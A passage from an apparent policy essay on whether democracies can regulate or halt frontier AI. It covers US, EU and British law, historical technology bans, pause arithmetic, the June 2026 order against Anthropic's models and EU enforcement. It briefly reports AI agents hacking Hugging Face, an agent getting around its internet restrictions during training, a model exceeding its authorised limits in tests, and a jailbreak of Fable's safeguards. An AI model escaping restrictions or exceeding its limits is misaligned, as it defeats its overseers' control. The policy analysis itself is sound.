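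Even with a majority in Congress, a party needs 60 of the 100 senators to pass most bills, because a minority can otherwise block a vote with a delaying tactic called the filibuster. Trump can then veto the bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) says that any AI legislation would be unlikely to become law while he is president, but that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

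Democrats do not need Trump's agreement to order executives to testify under oath or to demand company records. House committee leaders have asked five developers to report dangerous AI behaviour to Congress within 48 hours of detecting it, according to National Law Review. Hearings can give legislators the information they need to write binding limits, though they do not set those limits themselves.

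On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. National Law Review expects children's online safety and controls on chip exports to have the best chances of becoming law. This suggests that agreement is easiest on familiar problems, such as higher electricity bills and harm to children, and on ways of competing with China, such as limiting chip exports to it.

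### Delay in Europe and Britain

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then postponed part of it. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers, were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law moved the date to December 2027 for many of these uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

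In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI rules, arguing that they threatened Europe's ability to compete. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause to the rules for high-risk AI systems, and in November the Commission proposed one.

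The Commission explained the delay mainly by pointing out that standards bodies had not finished the technical documents that would tell companies how to comply, and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut costs for European businesses.

The EU's delay looks more like a response to missing standards and complaints about costs than to fear of losing the race to build frontier models, though competition with American and Chinese companies made those complaints more persuasive. The EU postponed duties that fall mainly on specialised products and on organisations that use AI, but kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models. The same amending law banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

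Britain has not passed a frontier AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It then won a large majority in the House of Commons, which gave it the votes to pass such a law. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. No frontier bill had followed by the autumn of 2026.

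Britain offers better evidence of the race argument's political power than the United States does. The British government had promised a law and faced neither a filibuster nor a presidential veto, yet it held back partly because of the policy of the United States, a close ally. It worried more about investment and diplomacy than about military defeat by China.

### Why are the laws weak?

The race argument clearly affects some decisions. Trump cited it when he cancelled the May order, and Johnson used it against emergency legislation. But the Trump administration also approved large sales of America's best chips to Chinese buyers, which one would not expect from a government that cared above all about staying ahead of China. Supporters of these sales can argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and help to pay for American research. Even so, the administration has been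 slower to act on the race argument when that means imposing a restriction that would cost American companies money.

Those sales fit better with the influence of business, as does the course of the May order, since the final testing period fell between what officials had drafted and what companies wanted. Yet lobbying cannot explain everything, because some of the largest companies supported rules that others opposed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the June order. It was also hard to win elections with money once AI became unpopular, although blocking a bill takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one.

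Lack of expertise explains why governments delay AI rules better than it explains why they refuse to pass them. The EU struggled to finish its technical standards, but US state legislatures wrote laws on frontier AI with fewer resources than Congress has. They asked developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, which requires less technical knowledge than setting a safety standard for every model.

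Some politicians also sincerely disagree about the danger. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". About half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Democrats who accept the danger still disagree about whether to respond with licences, liability or a new agency. A legislator who thinks the risk is small has no reason to accept even a minor burden from regulation, whatever China does.

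American institutions make all these obstacles harder to overcome. When a bill needs 60 senators and a president's signature, a minority can block it for any of these reasons, so public demand can stay high for years without producing a law. Congress did not pass a frontier safety law under President Biden either, and his 2023 executive order relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

Researchers could test whether fear of China or lobbying is decisive by looking at what changes politicians' minds. If it is fear of China, support for regulation should fall when Chinese models catch up and rise when China adopts similar rules. Politicians should also resist limits on training much more than rules on how hospitals use AI. If it is lobbying, politicians who receive more donations from AI companies should vote the way those companies want more often than party colleagues with similar views on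 China, and successive drafts of bills should move closer to what the companies asked for. Closed meetings make the influence of lobbying harder to check, so records of who proposed each change would be especially valuable.

If a lack of expertise is the problem, legislatures that hire technical staff should pass stronger laws. Serious accidents should shift opinions if the problem is disagreement about risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, several Republicans joined Democrats in proposing safety laws, which is some evidence of such a shift, but Trump did not change his position.

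The new Congress could provide a clearer test by taking up a bill to make the September accord's four layers of oversight compulsory. The companies that signed the accord have already promised to adopt them, so a law would add little cost or delay. If the companies supported the bill and Trump still vetoed it in the name of competition with China, their lobbying would be a poor explanation for its failure. Lobbying would be a much better explanation if they praised the accord in public but worked to defeat the bill.

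## Can a democracy halt the development of advanced AI?

None of the frontier AI laws that American states have passed would stop a company from building a more capable system. Some people believe that no democracy could halt development, even if most voters wanted it to. Their arguments come from a much older debate about whether societies control technology at all.

### Why a halt might be impossible

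Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this view in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described how people can lose control of a technology without choosing to, though he did not think machines had a will of their own. Cars, for instance, need roads, refineries and traffic police. Once a society has these, people adjust their aims to suit the car. Winner called this "reverse adaptation".

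AI may be going the same way. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026. Anyone who lent that money, or owns shares in the companies spending it, has a reason to oppose a halt. Winner thought citizens could resist such pressure only if they debated a technology before they came to depend on it.

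In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how competition could spread a technology over time even if most people would rather do without it. A society that adopts a technology with large military or economic benefits tends to defeat or outgrow one that refuses it. Japan's rulers, for example, had restricted firearms for about two centuries, but hurried to buy modern guns and ships after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

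This is the most general form of the race argument, but it still allows for some choice. Dafoe thought determinism explained large societies over long periods better than it explained one country over a few years. Japan limited modern weapons for two hundred years, though it could not refuse them for ever. By this reasoning, a permanent national ban on advanced AI would probably fail if AI brings decisive power, but a six-month pause might succeed.

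David Collingridge described a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could tolerate and correct. For AI, that is a reason to prefer models that a company can withdraw over open-weight ones.

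Law may also be too slow. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and national governments agree on a text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
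| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the AI Act was proposed, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. But they chose to make the last two years of the Act's timeline a grace period for companies. California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. A halt could also be quicker to write than the AI Act, which had to set out how hundreds of uses could continue safely.

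The last argument is about leakage, which occurs when an activity banned in one country continues in another. Leakage could make a national halt pointless, though not impossible. Democracies have stopped several technologies while other countries carried on, and the American supersonic airliner may be the closest comparison.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed the year before to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. American officials feared losing the country's lead in aviation. The government agreed to pay most of the cost of two prototypes and later chose Boeing to build them.

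Opposition grew as people learned what the aircraft would sound like. A plane flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang. In 1964 the government sent military jets over Oklahoma City to see whether residents would tolerate these sonic booms. After more than 1,200 booms in six months, about a quarter of the people surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Scientists later warned that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer, and economists doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself.

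President Nixon supported the supersonic airliner project. Its defenders warned that if the United States stopped, airlines would buy foreign aircraft and the country would lose jobs and exports. Congress ended the funding anyway in March 1971, with a Senate vote of 51 to 46. The House voted to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused. By then the government had spent about a billion dollars.

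The rival aircraft, Concorde and the Tu-144, had already flown, and neither programme stopped. But in 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The ban applied regardless of who had built the aircraft, so Concorde could not cross the United States at the speed that was its main attraction. When the airline Braniff offered Concorde flights between Washington and Dallas in 1979, its pilots had to stay below the speed of sound.

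The ban was only one reason Concorde sold badly. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy it a few months before the ban took effect, mainly because it was expensive to run. Fuel prices then rose sharply. British Airways and Air France ended up with 14 Concordes between them, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Boeing sold its slower 747 all over the world. The project's defenders had correctly predicted that other countries would continue, but they overestimated how much those countries would gain.

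Halting AI would be harder for Congress than halting Boeing's supersonic airliner was in 1971. Congress only had to stop funding the airliner, because Boeing would not continue without public money. AI companies raise their money privately, so Congress would have to forbid the work. A country can also prevent sonic booms by banning supersonic flights over its land, but an AI system can do damage from abroad. The US ban on those flights may not last either, since Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025.

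### Other technologies that democracies gave up

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum its voters decided by less than one percentage point never to switch it on. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. France and the Czech Republic kept theirs, so Austrians and Germans still live near reactors they cannot vote on. Coal replaced much of the electricity Germany lost, and Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

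Human germline editing means changing the genes of an embryo, sperm or egg in a way that children can inherit. Each year since 2015, Congress has renewed a budget provision that stops the US drug regulator from considering a trial of it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. No race followed, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

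Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States did not restart its programme. Nixon's advisers had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make them.

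In each of these cases, the country that stopped had a tolerable substitute. Airlines had the 747, Germany had coal and imported electricity, parents at risk of passing on a disease could usually screen embryos instead of editing them, and the United States had its nuclear weapons. That helps explain why restraint lasted even where rivals continued and, in the Soviet case, cheated.

Leaders may refuse to halt a technology when they see no substitute for it, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered work to go ahead, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. If advanced AI is worth as much as its developers expect, it is more like the hydrogen bomb than the supersonic airliner. The best substitute would be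 existing models, which companies could keep selling during a halt.

### Which countries could stop frontier training?

Most of the world's AI compute is in one democracy, the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives similar shares for the largest machines in March 2025, about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

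The US government could therefore stop most frontier training by giving orders to a small number of companies. No other democracy could do so by closing its own data centres. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. If Taiwan and the Netherlands stopped these deliveries, AI development would slow over several years, though the chips already in data centres would keep running.

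If a democracy halted development, China might still be able to continue despite its small share of the world's compute. Suppose one Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A data centre with 100,000 of them would take 29 days to pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If all these chips were used together, they could pass the threshold in less than five days. They are probably scattered among many owners, but China clearly has enough chips to keep training large models.

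Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. At the rate assumed above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit would prevent frontier training if the Commerce Department enforces it.

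China cannot quickly replace these chips with its own. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could therefore stop its own developers but only slow Chinese ones.

### The June order

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to disable both models for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

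The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a way past them. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

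About a week before the end of June, the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and access was due to resume on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

The order had some features of public control. An agency acting under a law passed by Congress set a binding limit, and the company obeyed within hours. The letter was also a familiar legal tool, since the department has regularly sent such private notices to companies that export chip technology to China, according to Just Security.

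But the government did not say what standard the models had failed to meet. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country.

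The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law applies fairly well to a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, which the department has traditionally treated as a service, not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

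The June order was therefore closer to executive discretion than to public control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is to switch models on and off. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent law.

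The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck, and that software has none. But here Anthropic was the bottleneck, because both models ran on servers it controlled. The letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the models' weights.

The order did not halt development either, because Anthropic could keep training new models. It exempted US citizens and permanent residents, including many born abroad, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate its effect when they argue that it locked most American AI engineers out of their own companies' best models. They reason that as many as 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born.

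Graylin and Rosenwasser also see signs of leakage. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the letter arrived, so the order can't have caused its development. But the order gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off.

### Bans, pauses and building permits

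In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt the development of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

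After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval for each release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Courts could also force companies to dissolve, a penalty that MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* calls the "corporate death penalty".

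Regulators might find the permanent ban hard to apply because they would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. According to a summary cited by MeriTalk, the bill also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Companies and regulators could argue for years about whether some existing models already meet that description.

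The pause has no fixed length. The new department would have to open and write its rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that Congress created in 2010, took a year just to open. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, allies and export controls, according to the sponsors' statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the American pause would start immediately, whether or not other countries joined. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it in the next one.

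States and towns can slow AI development by blocking new data centres, without regulating models. New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on 4 June 2026, although the governor had not signed it by the start of July. Illinois and Ohio paused tax incentives for data centres, and voters elsewhere approved dozens of local restrictions in November.

Local restrictions on building data centres can count fully as binding public control, but they do not affect chips already in use. A developer that cannot build in one state can look for a site in the next, much as polluting factories moved between neighbouring counties. Moratoria would slow developers nationwide only if sites with enough electricity began to run out. Some companies might then build abroad, leaving the US government with a smaller share of the world's compute to shut down if it later wanted a halt.

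### Pauses by the companies

AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour, until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

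In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and other work in which its most capable models use software tools, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses show that a developer can interrupt frontier training without destroying its business, although nothing required its competitors to wait.

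Competition had earlier led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause development. Its safety policy used to commit it to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

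But Anthropic's closest competitors are mostly American, so a single US law could make them pause together. That would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, though not the part that concerns China. Amodei's call in September to slow the industry down also depended on companies acting together. A private agreement among competitors to slow down could break US antitrust law, which is another reason for the government to be involved.

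### What would a pause buy?

Suppose the United States stopped all frontier development while its nearest rival was four months behind and continued at normal speed. A three-month pause would leave the United States one month ahead. A six-month pause would put the rival two months ahead, and a twelve-month pause would put it eight months ahead.

A six-month pause by American developers would delay the most advanced AI by only four months, and so would a twelve-month pause, because the rival would reach the Americans' level after four months and start to pass it. During the extra months, the United States would lose its lead without delaying the most advanced AI any further.

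The result is different if the rival depends on copying American advances. In the table, the middle column is for a rival that falls to half speed once it has nothing left to copy, and the last column is for a rival that cannot get past the American level on its own. Leads are measured in months of progress at normal speed, and delays are for the world's most advanced AI at the end of the pause.

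| US pause | Rival does not need to copy | Rival slows to half speed after catching up | Rival cannot pass the US alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US 1 month ahead; 3 months' delay | US 1 month ahead; 3 months' delay | US 1 month ahead; 3 months' delay |
| 6 months | Rival 2 months ahead; 4 months' delay | Rival 1 month ahead; 5 months' delay | Level; 6 months' delay |
| 12 months | Rival 8 months ahead; 4 months' delay | Rival 4 months ahead; 8 months' delay | Level; 12 months' delay |

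Copying matters a great deal in a twelve-month pause but makes no difference in a three-month one, because the rival would still have American advances to learn from when the shorter pause ended. Chinese developers both copy and innovate, so they probably fall between the first and last columns. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American lead is about 6.5 months and would be about 13 without distillation. This second-hand estimate suggests that copying helps China considerably.

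The size of the United States' lead matters just as much, and estimates vary widely. A six-month pause could leave the country slightly ahead if its lead is 6.5 months, but four months behind if its lead is two months.

A government could also try to increase its lead before pausing. ChinaTalk's headline claims that the new rule on rented chips will add six months to the United States' lead. If that is right, the country could pause for six months and still have the lead it has now. But the extra lead would probably build up slowly as Chinese developers ran short of chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

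A pause in training might set American developers back less than the table implies. They could keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, then restart with more computing power and make up some of the lost time. But their first new models would then be a larger jump than usual, and regulators would have less experience with similar models. A long pause could set developers back more than the table implies if researchers and investors left for countries where work continued.

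A joint pause would avoid most of these losses, but it would require the rival's consent and a way to check that the rival had stopped. If the United States paused alone, it would have to make quick use of the time. A rival four months behind might catch up while the new department under the Sanders bill was still hiring staff.

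## Can a large market make foreign developers follow its rules?

A government cannot close a laboratory in another country, but it can stop the laboratory's owner from selling to people within its own borders. The more the owner would lose by leaving that market, the stronger the threat. The European Union has few frontier developers at home, so it depends on this power far more than the United States does. It has this power because foreign developers want its roughly 450 million people as customers.

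### From California's cars to the Brussels Effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how a rich market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere through trade. Federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose sales in the largest state, so they built cars that met its limits, which made it easier for other states to adopt the same limits. German carmakers that exported to California had less reason to oppose strict rules in Europe, because they already knew how to comply. Vogel called this the California effect, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

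Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU could spread its rules abroad without seeking other countries' cooperation. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* contrasts this with treaties, which governments agree on, and sanctions, which they use to coerce each other. Companies adapt because they want to sell in the EU. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a Brussels consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws.

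Bradford set out five conditions for the effect:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| A large market | A company would lose more by leaving than by complying |
| Regulatory capacity | The government has the experts and penalties to enforce its rules |
| Strict rules | A product that meets them will usually satisfy weaker rules elsewhere |
| Targets that cannot leave | The rules protect consumers, who stay where they are, rather than capital, which can move |
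| Products that cannot be split by region | A separate version for one market would be too expensive, technically difficult or legally impossible |

If a company can easily make a separate European version of its product, it may follow EU rules in Europe and ignore them everywhere else. Europeans still get the protection they voted for, but people elsewhere benefit only if the company finds it easier to follow the EU rules worldwide. Scholars call this worldwide compliance the de facto Brussels Effect.

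In the de jure Brussels Effect, other governments copy the EU's law. Companies that have already paid to comply sometimes encourage this, because they want their local competitors to face the same cost.

### How well does AI fit the theory?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively expected both kinds of effect for parts of the law. They thought worldwide compliance was most likely among large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software.

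The EU's market is large enough. Bradford argues in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World* that few companies can do without trade with Europe. OpenAI threatened to leave in 2023 but quickly backed down, which fits that view. But a large population is not enough. China has three times as many people as the EU and, by Sheehan's account, the most burdensome AI rules in the world. American developers don't offer products such as ChatGPT there, so they don't build their models to Chinese standards.

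The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. It has fined technology companies for many years but has little experience examining frontier models. It is still building secure facilities to test them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU's rules are strict by American standards, since Congress has passed no law on frontier safety.

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells to European customers, wherever the model was trained. Developers cannot escape it by moving, because those customers stay in Europe. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that trained a model in Texas still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU was trying to avoid a gap like the one in Getty's case against Stability AI, where a British rule did not cover the London company because the rule depended on where the model was trained.

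EU rules on how developers build and test models will probably spread further than rules on how a chatbot treats its users, because companies can more easily limit the second kind of change to Europe. A developer that tests whether a model can help people make biological weapons, or removes pirated books from its training data, usually does so for every customer, because training a second frontier model just for Europe would cost far too much. People outside Europe can also read a safety document that the developer published for EU regulators. But the company can show an age check, a privacy notice or an AI label only to users whose internet address is in Europe.

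It is too early to judge the most confident part of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The evidence that other governments copy the Act is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one, and Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024. Neither Britain nor the US Congress has passed a similar law.

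California's SB 53 resembles the EU's rules for general-purpose models, since both involve safety plans and incident reports. But leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety plans, before either law applied to them. Some of the apparent Brussels Effect may therefore be companies doing what they had planned to do anyway.

### What Europe requires of developers

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have someone to deal with.

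Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the duties the act places on developers. Every developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

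The Act presumes that a model poses such "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then have outside experts test the model, and must monitor it after release and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these duties in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

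The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how to meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer had signed any of it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

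Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the law. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer can either sign the code or meet the same duties in another way. Signing mainly gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine an AI model directly and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, it can order a developer to withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

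For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, which is about eleven days' revenue. If the company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, the fine would equal 15% of a year's European sales. That would hurt but would seldom justify leaving the market. An order to withdraw its models would threaten all $8 billion of those sales.

### Enforcement since August 2026

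In late August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

Some requests to makers of advanced models covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier for new models, so some developers may have waited until they could be punished.

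The summer's hacking incidents gave the AI Office a more serious case. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 2026) cites officials who said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. On 6 November the AI Office sent the companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

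Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator cannot enforce a reporting duty well if it learns of some incidents only from the press.

Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, had already reported criticism of the Commission for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

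The companies may also have a legal defence, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act would apply once a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. No court has ruled on this. If the official is right, the EU has some influence over what developers do before they release a model, rather than only after they put it on the market.

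Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Virkkunen said such requests are always the first step. The lack of a fine after four months therefore tells us little about whether the Commission is willing to impose one.

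EU penalties have changed what American companies do in other fields. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. In September Google stopped favouring its own services in its European search results, etailment reports. The Commission has also been investigating X since January, under an EU law on online content, over sexual images that its Grok chatbot produced.

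### The Italian order against ChatGPT

Italy provides the best-documented case of a regulator making a frontier developer change its product. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

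On 11 April the Garante suspended the order and listed the changes it wanted. ThePrint reports that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had addressed issues including users' right to refuse the use of their personal data for training. OpenAI gave people across Europe a form to object to that use, made its privacy policy easier to find before sign-up, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

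Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italian pressure may have contributed to this global change, though OpenAI might already have planned it. OpenAI could more easily limit the age check to one country.

Some Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches rose 52 points above the expected level on a 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. The researchers had no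 data on VPN use, so they could not tell how many people kept using ChatGPT.

Estimates of the block's economic cost vary widely:

| Study | Effect on programmers in Italy |
|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About a 50% drop in output for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | No significant overall effect on output |
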